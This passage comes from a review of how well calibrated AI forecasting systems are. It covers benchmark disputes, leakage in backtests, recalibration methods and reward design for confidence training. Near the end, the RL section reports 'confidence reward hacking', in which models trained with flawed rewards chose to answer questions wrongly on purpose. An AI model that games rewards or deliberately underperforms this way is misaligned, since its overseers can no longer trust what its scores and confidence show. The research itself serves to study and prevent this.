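These figures probably understate how well most of the models did, because the prompt was ambiguous. Each model had to give a yes-or-no answer and then its confidence that the answer was "yes". After answering "no", a model could give either the probability of the event or its confidence in "no". Nel scored every number as the probability of the event. But GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times and gave only one number below 50, so its numbers seem to be its confidence in whichever answer it gave. When it correctly answered "no" with 95% confidence, Nel's scoring treated this as a 95% forecast that the event would happen.

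| Model | "No" answers | Numbers below 50 | Reported ECE | Average confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 191 | 177 | 0.120 | 4.5 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 204 | 42 | 0.284 | 9.4 points |
| Qwen3-235B | 228 | 117 | 0.297 | 16.0 points |
| Kimi-K2 | 211 | 70 | 0.298 | 12.3 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 231 | 1 | 0.395 | 14.8 points |

The last column avoids most of the problem. It compares the share of correct yes-or-no answers with the average confidence, counting a 5% forecast as 95% confidence in "no". All five models are still overconfident by this measure, but GPT-5.2 is no longer the worst. When it gave a number above 90, the event happened about a third of the time, but its yes-or-no answer was right 72% of the time. If its numbers were confidence in its own answers, the published averages imply a Brier score of about 0.25, close to the base rate's 0.24. Nel's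 finding that four of the five models did worse than the base rate is therefore unreliable.

Claude's probabilities mostly match its answers, so its results are easier to interpret. Its probabilities were too extreme at both ends. It gave 36 events a probability below 10%, and seven of them happened, although its probabilities implied two. It gave 20 events a probability of at least 90%, and 14 of them happened, although its probabilities implied 19. Its ECE of 0.120 somewhat overstates the miscalibration, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster would get about 0.06 by chance on this many questions.

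Nel also concludes that extended reasoning harms calibration, because GPT-5.2 used by far the most reasoning and had the highest ECE. But the ambiguity distorts that ECE most, and the test didn't include GPT-5.2 with less reasoning. On LifeEval, the reasoning models were much better calibrated than the chat models.

### Football matches and betting returns

AI forecasts aren't always overconfident. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) asked seven model versions for the probabilities of a home win, a draw and an away win 24 hours before football matches, varying the prompt and the model's access to information. The stated probabilities broadly matched how often the outcomes occurred. Several probability ranges deviated, but in no consistent direction.

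Those curves describe the average of the seven versions' probabilities, so the result is weaker than it seems. If one version gives a team 90% and another gives it 60%, their average is 75%. Averaging moderates the most extreme forecasts, so the average can be well calibrated even if most of the versions are overconfident.

The models also rated their overall confidence in each forecast, separately from the three probabilities. The researchers ranked these ratings within each model and setting. The share of matches in which the likeliest outcome occurred rose from 49.8% in the lowest-rated group to 73.1% in the highest. The ratings helped identify the better forecasts, although they weren't probabilities of being right.

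Trading results are harder to interpret, because profit depends on knowing something that the market price doesn't reflect. The abstract of PolyBench, listed in RePEc's *nep-for New Economics Papers* (2026), reports that five of seven models lost money in a test on live prediction markets "despite uniformly high stated confidence". *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* relays one founder's account of using a specialized system to turn $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will lose money if it knows less than the market, and better information can make an overconfident forecaster profitable.

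### Parity with the best human forecasters

The largest claims for AI forecasting compare its accuracy with people's. ForecastBench tests AI systems against superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Half its questions are "dataset questions", which a program generates from templates and data series such as share prices or conflict statistics. The rest are "market questions" from prediction markets and forecasting platforms.

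In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from the startup Cassi AI, breaks each question into sub-questions, searches for current information and combines forecasts from several models. It was the first named system to rank above the median superforecaster forecast on market questions.

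The test behind this claim measures how surprising the observed gap would be if accuracy were equal. The one-sided p-value was 0.41 for Cassi, about 0.15 for xAI's two submissions and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's. None of these is low enough to reject equality, but a test with wide margins of error can miss a real difference. The institute calls the results more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead.

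A second comparison comes from Metaculus, a forecasting platform that runs regular tournaments for AI bots. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) analyzes its Spring 2026 tournament, which had 173 bots and 297 scored questions. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions, and Metaculus hid their forecasts from the bots. It then combined the professionals into one team and the ten best bots into another.

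The head-to-head score compares the logarithms of the probabilities the two teams gave to the actual outcome. On a yes-or-no question, a score of −20 means the bots gave that outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did. The bot team averaged −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026 (95% confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37). In spring 2026, the Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The bots were behind on yes-or-no questions (−2.51) and ahead on numerical ones (3.47), though these subsets are small.

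The gap between bots and Pros had almost vanished by summer 2026. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the top ten bots scored −0.26 (p = 0.935). Four of the ten Pros beat every individual bot, down from nine in spring. A team of all 274 bots did much worse, scoring −12.08. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that in November AI forecasters equaled or beat top humans on traditional questions, and that general-purpose models were about six months behind the specialized systems. It is still unclear how well this performance carries over to less common questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a market crash.

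### What equal accuracy leaves open

Two forecasters can be equally accurate but very differently calibrated. A forecaster who gives every event an 80% chance has a Brier score of 0.16 if 80% of the events happen. Another who gives every event a 99% chance also scores 0.16 if 84% happen, even though 16% of the events failed to happen instead of the predicted 1%.

ForecastBench and Metaculus compare AI systems with top forecasters, but the published calibration results come from other tests. Matching top forecasters on either one therefore doesn't show whether events a system rates 90% likely happen about 90% of the time.

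| Test | What it tested | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|
| KalshiBench | Five models with only the question text | Stated probabilities against observed frequencies, ECE and Brier score |
| LLM-SoccerArena | Seven model versions, averaged | Calibration curves and Brier score |
| ForecastBench parity result | Specialized systems, many with search and market prices | Ranks, overall scores and p-values |
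| Metaculus, spring and summer 2026 | Teams of bots against teams of Pros | Relative scores |

Rankings can even favor miscalibrated forecasters. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* describes a hypothetical forecaster in 2023 answering many questions about US politics in 2025. Most of the answers depend on the presidential election, which the forecaster thinks either party is equally likely to win. An honest forecaster averages over both results. One who assumes a particular winner will score very well if that party wins and badly if it loses, which gives a much better chance of finishing first. On a leaderboard with hundreds of entries, the top one may owe part of its place to overconfident guesses that turned out to be right. Testing over several disjoint periods would reveal this, because the same gamble rarely succeeds every time.

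ForecastBench publishes its forecasts, so anyone could compute calibration curves for the leading systems. The superforecasters' calibration is harder to measure because only 57 of their market questions have resolved, too few to detect a small calibration error.

### A human baseline from 2024

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, responded to the parity claim within days in *Not So Fast*. It objects that ForecastBench compares AI models that keep improving with human forecasts that stopped in July 2024. The people who made those forecasts worked largely alone and hardly updated them, whereas superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and revise often. The company also disputes the choice of questions. One of the "market questions" was whether Lionel Messi would score more World Cup goals than Cristiano Ronaldo, which Good Judgment considers really a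 dataset question and far from what decision-makers ask.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) explains how ForecastBench compares forecasts made two years apart. For each market question, ForecastBench subtracts the market price's squared error from the forecaster's, so a negative score means the forecaster beat the market. The superforecasters' squared error averaged 0.0830 and the market's averaged 0.1003 on the same questions, for an adjusted score of −0.0173. Cassi's system scored −0.0220 on later questions. The comparison doesn't require both to answer the same questions, but it assumes that markets were equally hard to beat in 2024 and 2026. If markets have improved since 2024, perhaps because AI systems now trade on them, the method understates the newer forecasters' skill.

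Uneven difficulty is a related concern, because forecasters generally do better relative to the market when the market price is near 50%. Dominus reweighted the superforecasters' questions to account for this, and the expected score changed by only 0.0006. This answers the statistical objection, but not the complaint that the questions have little practical use.

Metaculus's comparison is less open to the criticism that the human baseline is frozen, because its Pros answer the same questions as the bots in the same season. Good Judgment cited Metaculus for the claim that Pros lead "by a large margin", which was true in three of the four seasons up to mid-2025. The spring results, published in September, no longer support that claim. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged in its announcement that its extrapolation becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new superforecaster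 round for fall 2026. It had published no results from that round by early December.

### Copying the market price

The most important objection for calibration is that a system may get its probability from a market. ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price from ten days before the forecast is due. According to Good Judgment, the institute had earlier found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was shown.

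Dominus calculated what forecasters would score by submitting the market price they were shown, unchanged. In August 2026, this "copier line" was 70.93 on the Brier Index for market questions. Superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system scored 76.6, but 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries were at or below the line, so they would have done at least as well by copying the price.

Dominus also tested 527 entries separately and found that 442 were significantly worse than the market. None was significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. The adjusted scores in this test use the market price on the due date, although Dominus describes the entries as losing to the price they were handed. The due-date price includes ten more days of news and is more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.0767 against 0.0843, so the test is too harsh on entries that saw only the older price. The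 results for Cassi and the superforecasters are more impressive for the same reason, since both had better average scores than the newer price. Their p-values before the correction were 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus argues that these two deserve separate attention because others had singled them out in advance.

ForecastBench runs its own baseline models on identical questions with and without the market price. Their median Brier Index was 51.5 without the price, barely better than always forecasting 50%, and 68.1 with it, still short of the copier line. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from the company Vaticinus Research, similarly finds that general models added almost nothing to the market price over 25 ForecastBench rounds, while superforecasters added far more.

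An AI forecast can be close to the market price without having been copied from it. About half the market questions have prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, and any competent forecaster will be close to the market on those. Human forecasters also use prices. One superforecaster wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* proposes scoring each system on its advantage over the crowd, in which case every forecaster can be given the price. ForecastBench's adjusted market score already works this way, though the published index doesn't show which value means no advantage.

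If a market is well calibrated, a system that repeats its prices will be too, even if the system cannot judge uncertainty. The system's calibration curve is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform on a question that no market covers, such as whether a particular supplier will deliver late. The baseline models' 51.5 suggests that the difference could be large, although a system that searches for evidence should do better than a plain model.

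### OptimismBench and probabilities that don't add up

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, looked for errors in a consistent direction, which ECE hides because it ignores the sign of each error. They gave 16 models 60 short scenarios, such as someone taking an exam, and asked separately for the probability of success and of failure. Their measure, in percentage points, is

Skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure))

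A consistent model scores zero. Fourteen models scored between +4.2 and +16.6, which Cho and Koshiyama interpret as optimism. Claude Opus 4.6 scored −5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored −7.7, which they interpret as pessimism.

The formula doesn't support those labels. It is the same as adding the two probabilities and subtracting 100, so swapping them doesn't change the score. A model that gives 60% to success and 50% to failure scores +10, and so does one that gives the reverse. An optimistic model that gives 90% to success and 10% to failure, when each is equally likely, scores zero. In the opening example of *OptimismBench*, a startup has a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure, which scores −15 and would count as pessimism. Cho and Koshiyama also compare the average for each framing with 50%, but the scenarios have no true probabilities, so an average above 50% might be right.

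Most of the models tested give an event and its opposite probabilities that add up to more than 100%. They tend to overrate whichever outcome the question names. Such a model can't be well calibrated on both wordings of a question, and whether it looks overconfident on a test depends partly on how the questions are phrased. Explicitly warning GPT-5.4 about optimism removed only about a third of this skew. Later training lowered the skew in all five Qwen models tested and raised it in all four Llama models.

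When a scenario stated the base rate, all the models repeated it and the skew disappeared. Like the ForecastBench results, this suggests that the models' calibration depends heavily on whether someone has given them a number.

### Leakage in tests on past events

ForecastBench and the Metaculus tournaments collect forecasts before the outcomes are known. In tests on past events, leakage can happen in several ways.

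Sometimes a question's inclusion in a test gives away its answer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives the example of a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so a model tested in 2025 could use the date to infer that the answer is no, because otherwise the question could not have been graded yet. In one earlier dataset, at least 3.8% of the questions had resolved early in a way that gave the answer away, and in another at least 10% had. Questions that researchers generate from later news have a related problem, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. In one such set, even weak classifiers got more than 80% of the answers right.

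Search can also leak information about later events. Search engines can restrict results by date, but pages change after publication. One page dated January 2024 mentioned the Nobel Peace Prize that Nihon Hidankyo won that October. Later events can also affect how results are ranked. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 returned prominent results about the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the pandemic.

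Training cutoffs are unreliable too. GPT-4o's responses denied any knowledge of events after its stated cutoff of October 2023, but when a prompt gave the cutoff as November, it described a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on November 15. The description may have been a guess, since newspapers had already discussed the meeting in October. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* recommends leaving a gap of a few months after the cutoff. KalshiBench leaves almost no gap for two of its models, which have a stated cutoff of October 2025, because its questions closed in October and November. The models' weak scores suggest that little information about the outcomes leaked.

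Zhang and Stadie (2026) show in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that comparing a model's scores before and after its cutoff is not a valid test for leakage. They scored five leading models on ForecastBench questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so none could have memorized the answers. Four still did noticeably better on the earlier questions. Models know more about the period just before their cutoff, and as that knowledge becomes stale, their scores decline in a way that looks the same as leakage.

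Zhang and Stadie propose two better checks for leakage. The first looks for a sudden drop in performance exactly at the model's cutoff, which suggests leakage because knowledge normally goes stale gradually. The second compares the model with a similar one whose cutoff is too early for it to have seen the answers. These checks found leakage that the researchers had planted in test models. In leading models, they found one sign of leakage at a cutoff, and no significant leakage in five models that would have looked suspicious under the usual check.

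A little leakage goes a long way. In Zhang and Stadie's model, leaked information pulls an honest forecast part of the way toward the outcome:

forecast = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome

If a forecast is pulled toward the outcome (1 or 0) with strength w, its error is multiplied by 1 − w and its squared error by (1 − w)². Pulling every forecast halfway to the outcome therefore lowers the model's Brier score by 75%.

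The same formula makes a well-calibrated forecaster look far too cautious. Suppose a forecaster gives each of a set of events a 70% chance, and 70% of them happen. A halfway pull toward the actual outcome changes the forecast to 85% for each event that happens and 35% for each one that doesn't. All the events forecast at 85% then happen, and none of those forecast at 35% do. Zhang and Stadie use this pattern as a warning sign, though a model's own overconfidence can hide it. Excessive hedging in a test on past events may therefore be a result of leakage.

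Recalibration can further confuse such comparisons. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review from Metaculus, describes a test on 177 past questions in which a language model appeared to beat the human crowd, with a Brier score of 0.0934 against 0.0952. The model's original score was 0.0999, and it beat the crowd only after the researchers applied a statistical correction to its forecasts but not to the crowd's.

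### Overconfidence and excessive hedging

KalshiBench found AI forecasts to be overconfident, while *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system whose forecasts had to be corrected because they hedged toward 50%. Both findings can be right, because the tests differ in ways that affect the result.

Question difficulty is one of them. The KalshiBench models answered 64–69% of their questions correctly, with average confidence of 74–82%. On ForecastBench, about half the market questions have prices close to 0% or 100%. A model that says 80% most of the time will be overconfident on the Kalshi questions and too cautious on questions where the right forecast is 97%. This is the hard-easy effect that LifeEval found, and it would appear even if both benchmarks tested the same models.

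Access to information also affects calibration. Models without search have to estimate probabilities from general knowledge, and on KalshiBench their estimates were too extreme. A system that reads market prices starts from a usually sensible estimate, but it may stay too close to that estimate or move away from it in the wrong direction. Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test in which an AI system forecast Federal Reserve decisions and relied heavily on market trackers. Before the September 2025 rate cut, the market-implied probability of a cut was in the low 90s, the AI's forecast dipped below 90%, and superforecasters said 100%. The superforecasters were closest on that occasion, but a single event can't show whether 90% was too low.

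Combining forecasts also makes them less extreme. Cassi's system, the Metaculus bot teams and the football curves all rely on several models, whereas KalshiBench scored each model alone. Calibration also varies by model. On the same Kalshi questions, the gap between confidence and accuracy was 4.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 16 points for Qwen3-235B. A finding about one model is therefore weak evidence about another, including the newer models that have replaced these two.

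ForecastBench's paired runs could separate some of these causes, because the same models answered the same questions with and without the market price. Dominus compared the runs' overall scores. Calibration curves from the same runs would show whether seeing the price improves a model's calibration or only its accuracy.

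## Recalibrating stated probabilities and training for calibration

When an AI forecaster's errors follow a steady pattern, users can adjust its probabilities after it states them. Developers can also train the model to state better probabilities. Adjustment takes little compute and works on closed commercial models, but it usually uses only the stated probability. Training takes far more compute and can change how the model arrives at that probability.

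### Platt scaling

The most common adjustment is Platt scaling, which John Platt introduced in 1999 for an older type of classifier. It works on log-odds, written logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)). The log-odds are 0 at 50%, 0.85 at 70% and 2.94 at 95%, with the same values made negative at 30% and 5%. The function σ turns log-odds back into a probability, so the adjusted forecast is

p′ = σ(a + b · logit p)

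With a = 0, a forecast of 50% stays where it is, and the slope b moves other forecasts away from 50% or toward it. A slope of 1.5 turns 70% into about 78% and 30% into about 22%, which forecasters call extremizing. A slope of 0.5 turns 95% into about 81% and 5% into about 19%, which suits an overconfident model.

The intercept a moves every forecast toward yes or toward no. Together with a slope below 1, it can shrink forecasts toward a base rate other than 50%. If the base rate is 30% and the slope is 0.5, an intercept of −0.42 leaves a 30% forecast unchanged and lowers a 95% forecast to 74%.

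Users normally choose a and b by logistic regression, which finds the values that would have given the best logarithmic score on past questions. Isotonic regression, a more flexible alternative, replaces stated probabilities with how often the predicted events happened in past data, while ensuring that a higher forecast never ends up below a lower one.

The right direction to adjust forecasts depends on how often the events happen. Moving forecasts from 70% to 78% improves the expected Brier score only if such events happen more than 74% of the time, the midpoint between the two. If they happen 70% of the time, the adjustment makes calibrated forecasts miscalibrated.

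### Averaging repeated forecasts

A language model that researches the same question twice can reach quite different probabilities, because one run may miss an important article or settle on the wrong base rate. Averaging several runs reduces this noise. The squared error of the mean forecast is never higher than the average squared error of the individual forecasts, because that average equals the squared error of the mean plus the variance of the forecasts. If two runs give 90% and 60% to an event that happens, their squared errors are 0.01 and 0.16, which average 0.085. Their mean, 75%, has a squared error of 0.0625, which is lower by 0.0225, the variance of the two forecasts.

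Averaging forecasts in log-odds gives more weight to extreme forecasts than averaging the probabilities directly. For forecasts of 90% and 60%, the result is 79% instead of 75%, and for 99% and 50%, it is 91% instead of about 75%. A forecast of 0% or 100% has infinite log-odds, so a single run with that forecast would determine the result. This method therefore needs limits that keep individual forecasts away from 0% and 100%.

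Averages can be too cautious even when every forecast in them is reasonable. Suppose an event starts with even odds, and two forecasters each find an independent piece of evidence that would justify 70% by itself. Together the evidence justifies odds of (7/3)² to 1, or about 84%, but either kind of average gives 70%. Doubling the average log-odds gives the correct answer. If both forecasters had read the same article, 70% would be right. The right amount of extremizing therefore depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps, and runs of a single model are likely to overlap heavily.

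*AIA Forecaster*, a report from a laboratory at the investment firm Bridgewater, proves that extremizing an average is a special case of Platt scaling. Extremizing n forecasts means multiplying their average log-odds by a factor d:

logit p̂ = (d / n) Σ logit pᵢ

This is Platt scaling with a = 0 and b = d, applied to the log-odds average. The two techniques come from different literatures, but the only difference is that Platt scaling normally fits the factor to data, while extremizing can use a value fixed in advance. The Bridgewater system uses √3, or about 1.73, which Neyman and Roughgarden proposed in 2022. This factor turns 60% into 67% and 70% into 81%.

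The system also tries to improve on the plain average. A model that read ten forecasts and wrote its own did worse than the average because it gave outliers too much weight. In the final design, a supervising model looks for disagreements among the forecasts and runs new searches to settle them. Its revised probability replaces the average only when its stated confidence in the revision is high. On ForecastBench questions from July 2024, this supervisor scored 0.1125, compared with 0.1199 for a single run picked at random.

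### How much correction has helped

On the same questions, a fixed slope of √3 lowered the system's Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076. *AIA Forecaster* attributes the gain to correcting the models' tendency to hedge toward 50%, which probably comes from training on human preferences. In one example, a swimming record had stood for 14 years, so a model estimated that the chance of someone breaking it was about 0.13% a week. That implies roughly a 99.4% chance that the record would last the month. The model allowed for an upcoming championship, then lowered its forecast from 98% to 97% to cover unknowns.

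The evidence that models in particular hedge is weaker than the gain suggests. On these questions, the best slope for superforecasters' forecasts was 1.72, almost the same as the one applied to the AI system, although the AI's own best slope was 2.27. The questions were also about past events, where leakage makes forecasts look too cautious. By the report's estimate, 1.65% of search results contained later information. Another of the report's examples of hedging, a 60% forecast that a bond index would rise over a month, was close to the historical rate of about 61%.

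Metaculus found a larger gain when it applied Platt scaling to bots' forecasts from two quarterly tournaments. The Brier score improved by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and by 0.005 on multiple-choice questions. A calibration error adds its square to the Brier score, so a gain of 0.016 is equivalent to removing an error of about 13 percentage points from every forecast. The Bridgewater gain is equivalent to removing about 8 points.

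*Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator, a small language model that corrects another model's forecast using the question as well as the forecast itself. The calibrator produces a probability distribution over the event's chance of happening. The mean is the corrected forecast, and the spread measures how uncertain that forecast is. For example, Beta(3, 2) and Beta(30, 20) both have a mean of 60%, but their standard deviations are 20 and 7 percentage points.

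The calibrator can't learn from outcomes alone which of the two to choose, because both give the event the same probability. Dai and colleagues therefore also trained it on human forecasts. They used the spread of individual forecasts for Metaculus questions and the spread of prices over time for the prediction market Polymarket. The resulting uncertainty estimates predicted the size of forecast errors more reliably than the confidence that models stated in their own forecasts. Few measures separate from the probability itself have passed a test against outcomes.

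The researchers fitted the corrections on Metaculus and Polymarket questions, then tested them on later questions from the same platforms and then on questions from Kalshi. The table gives the results for one open model, Qwen3-32B.

| Qwen3-32B forecasts | Brier score, same platforms | ECE, same platforms | Brier score, Kalshi | ECE, Kalshi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As stated | 0.158 | 0.111 | 0.238 | 0.097 |
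| Platt scaling | 0.142 | 0.079 | 0.251 | 0.148 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.137 | 0.040 | 0.244 | 0.141 |
| Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator | 0.133 | 0.046 | 0.228 | 0.059 |

On the familiar platforms, the simple methods achieved most of the improvement. For Claude Sonnet 4, Platt scaling lowered the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.129, and the calibrator lowered it to 0.125. Much of the benefit seems to come from learning how often such questions resolve to yes. Given only the question, without a forecast, the calibrator scored 0.140, slightly better than Claude's uncorrected forecasts. It was worse than Claude, however, at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not.

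### When a fitted rule fails

Platt scaling and isotonic regression made Qwen3-32B's calibration worse on Kalshi. The most likely reason is that the mix of questions differed. The model's forecasts were on the right side of 50% for about 80% of questions on the original platforms but only about 60% on Kalshi, and a correction that suits easy questions leaves forecasts too extreme on hard ones. Dai and colleagues also used a version of Platt scaling that takes the probability itself instead of its log-odds, so no setting leaves every forecast unchanged. This can't fully explain the result, because isotonic regression doesn't have that limitation and also made calibration worse.

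*AIA Forecaster* reports a milder version of the problem. Fitting the slope to other ForecastBench questions from the same round improved the Brier score by 0.0069. Fitting it to an older set of questions improved the score by only 0.0036, less than the 0.0064 gained with a fixed slope of √3, a constant taken from theory.

A recalibration rule fitted to too few resolved questions can also be wrong. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster answers 50 questions, giving 70% or 30% on half of them and 90% or 10% on the rest. The correct slope is 1, but the fitted slope would fall between about 0.5 and 1.5 in 95% of such samples. Someone could therefore wrongly conclude that the forecasts need strong shrinkage or strong extremizing. Narrowing the range to 0.9–1.1 takes about 1,300 questions.

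A recalibration rule fitted to one version of a model can make the next version's forecasts worse. If a slope of 1.5 was right for a cautious model and its successor is well calibrated, the rule turns the successor's 90% forecasts into 96%, even though one in ten of those events won't happen. In one of Dai and colleagues' tests, Platt scaling raised the ECE of a model already trained for forecasting from 0.046 to 0.061. An old rule can also distort forecasts when market prices are added to the prompt, if the prices are well calibrated and the model mostly repeats them. Forecasts made with and without a price therefore need separate rules, and users need to refit both whenever the model changes.

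### The ranking stays the same

Platt scaling with a positive slope is an increasing function, so applying the same correction to every forecast keeps them in the same order and can't improve discrimination. In the Brier decomposition, only the reliability term changes. Lowering every 90% forecast to 80% may make them right on average, but it doesn't identify which of them were mistakes.

Dai and colleagues' results show this. Claude Sonnet 4's forecasts ranked a randomly chosen event that happened above one that didn't 72.3% of the time, both before and after Platt scaling. The Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator raised this to 74.2%, because it takes the question as input and can adjust two identical forecasts differently. Averaging ten runs of Qwen3-32B also changed the ranking, raising the figure from 66.1% to 70.0%.

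### Why a reward for correct answers permits false certainty

Reinforcement learning trains a model by having it write several responses to each question, scoring them, and making the better-scoring ones more likely. For mathematics and factual questions, developers commonly give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong one, whatever confidence the model states. If a model has a 30% chance of being right, its expected reward is 0.3 whether it writes "30% confident" or "99% confident". *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) notes that nothing in this objective lowers the confidence of a wrong answer.

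Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a Brier term. If c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, the reward is

R = c − (q − c)²

If an answer has probability p of being correct and the model states confidence q, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)². For a given answer, this is highest when q = p, where it equals p². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct and stating its actual probability of being correct. If that probability is 60%, stating 60% earns 0.36 on average, while stating 99% earns about 0.21.

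Both parts of the reward matter. With the Brier term alone, the 60% answer stated honestly earns −0.24, while an obviously wrong answer given 0% confidence earns zero, the maximum score. Keeping the correctness term but replacing the Brier term with the logarithmic score doesn't work either, because the honest 60% answer then earns −0.07, still less than the wrong answer's zero.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, call this problem "confidence reward hacking" and work out which rewards prevent it. A reward must make honest confidence optimal, and the expected reward for an honest response must rise with its probability p of being correct. If the Brier term has weight k, the expected reward is p − kp(1 − p), which always rises with p only if k is at most 1. With k = 2, an honest attempt with a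 40% chance of being right has an expected reward of −0.08, so the model would earn more by failing on purpose. In their experiments, models trained with flawed rewards sometimes chose questions to get wrong, while the safe rewards resisted this.

A yes-or-no forecast avoids the problem if the model states only the probability of the event. The model can't replace the event with one that is certain to fail, so the Brier score alone is a suitable reward.

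### Calibration on trained and new tasks

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model often had good reason to be unsure. They then tested the model on this task and on six other sets of questions.

In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) asked the model for its confidence before and after it reasoned. Confidence stated before reasoning can only estimate how likely the model is to solve the problem, so they scored it against the model's success rate over several attempts. They scored the later confidence against whether the particular answer was correct. They trained the model on mathematics and also tested it on three other sets.

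| Study | Reward | Accuracy, trained task | ECE, trained task | Average ECE, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| | Correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| | Correctness and Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Finlay and colleagues, 7B model | None for correctness or calibration | 76.1% | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| | Correctness | 78.9% | 0.21 | 0.57 |
| | Correctness and Brier term | 78.6% | 0.09 | 0.29 |
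| | CALIBER | 78.0% | 0.03 | 0.16 |

After training only for correctness, the models seem to give every answer 100% confidence. That would explain why, in both studies, their ECE on the trained task equals their error rate and their confidence is no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. In Damani and colleagues' study, ECE on the trained task still fell from 0.53 to 0.37, but only because the model became more accurate.

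Adding the Brier term reduced accuracy by about one percentage point or less. The reward improved calibration more than the written analysis of uncertainty did. When Damani and colleagues prompted the correctness-trained model to analyze its uncertainty, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier term had an ECE of 0.03 with the analysis and 0.09 when instructed to skip it.

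Calibration carried over only partly to new tasks. An average ECE of 0.21 is far better than 0.46 but still too large to take the percentages at face value. The CALIBER model did worst on a set of obscure factual questions, where it was right 5% of the time and had an ECE of 0.30. Its results on the trained task may also be slightly inflated, because Finlay and colleagues chose each method's best training checkpoint using the same questions on which they report results. They didn't use the new tasks to choose checkpoints.

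Another method in the CALIBER comparison gave a 30-billion-parameter model an ECE of 0.023, almost the same as CALIBER's 0.022. But the model's confidence was higher for a correct answer than for a wrong one only 51% of the time, compared with 80% for CALIBER, so the model had learned little more than its average accuracy.

Wang and colleagues found that small reasoning models rarely state a confidence below 50%, and they explain why such habits persist after training. Reinforcement learning can reward only the values that a model tries. If a model says 95% in 99 of 100 responses, training has few other values to compare that with, even if 40% would be much better. After training with the Brier term, their model was 39 percentage points less accurate on one mathematics test than on another, but its average confidence was only 10 points lower.

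To address this, Wang and colleagues first put the model through ordinary fine-tuning on examples spread across the whole confidence scale. On general reasoning tasks unlike the training data, this lowered the ECE of the Brier-trained model from 0.31 to 0.18. Even without the extra stage, the chance of ranking a right answer above a wrong one rose from 72% to 82% on their mathematics tests, so their claim that the Brier term failed to improve discrimination during training doesn't hold throughout their results.

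### Training on real outcomes

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on the outcomes of real events, scoring its forecasts with the Brier score. They began with 10,000 Polymarket questions and later added 100,000 that a program had generated. They trained the model on each question once, in chronological order, and gave it news headlines from before the forecast date. They then tested it on 1,265 later questions.

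| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| Trained with modified GRPO | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| Trained with ReMax, seven runs combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Training improved both accuracy and calibration, though the market price was still much more accurate. *FutureWorld* (2026) points out that the model was not trained to search for information, since it worked only from headlines the researchers had collected.

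The modification to GRPO, a common training algorithm, matters because the standard version can make a model overconfident even with a good reward. Standard GRPO compares several responses to the same question by subtracting the group's average reward from each response's reward, then dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening, and two responses forecast 90% and 99%. The 99% forecast scores slightly better if the event happens and much worse if it doesn't, so the 90% forecast has the better Brier score on average. But with only two responses, dividing by the standard deviation gives the better one +1 and the worse one −1, regardless of the gap between their scores. The 99% forecast gets +1 nine times out of ten, so training pushes the model toward overconfidence.

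Turtel and colleagues saw this happen with standard GRPO, where 39.3% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0% or 100%. Removing the division reduced the share to 7.9%, but some responses then switched between English and Chinese or turned into gibberish. They added penalties for such text and a bonus for better explanations. These changes made training more stable, but the reward no longer depended only on the forecast.

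### Different scoring rules, different forecasters

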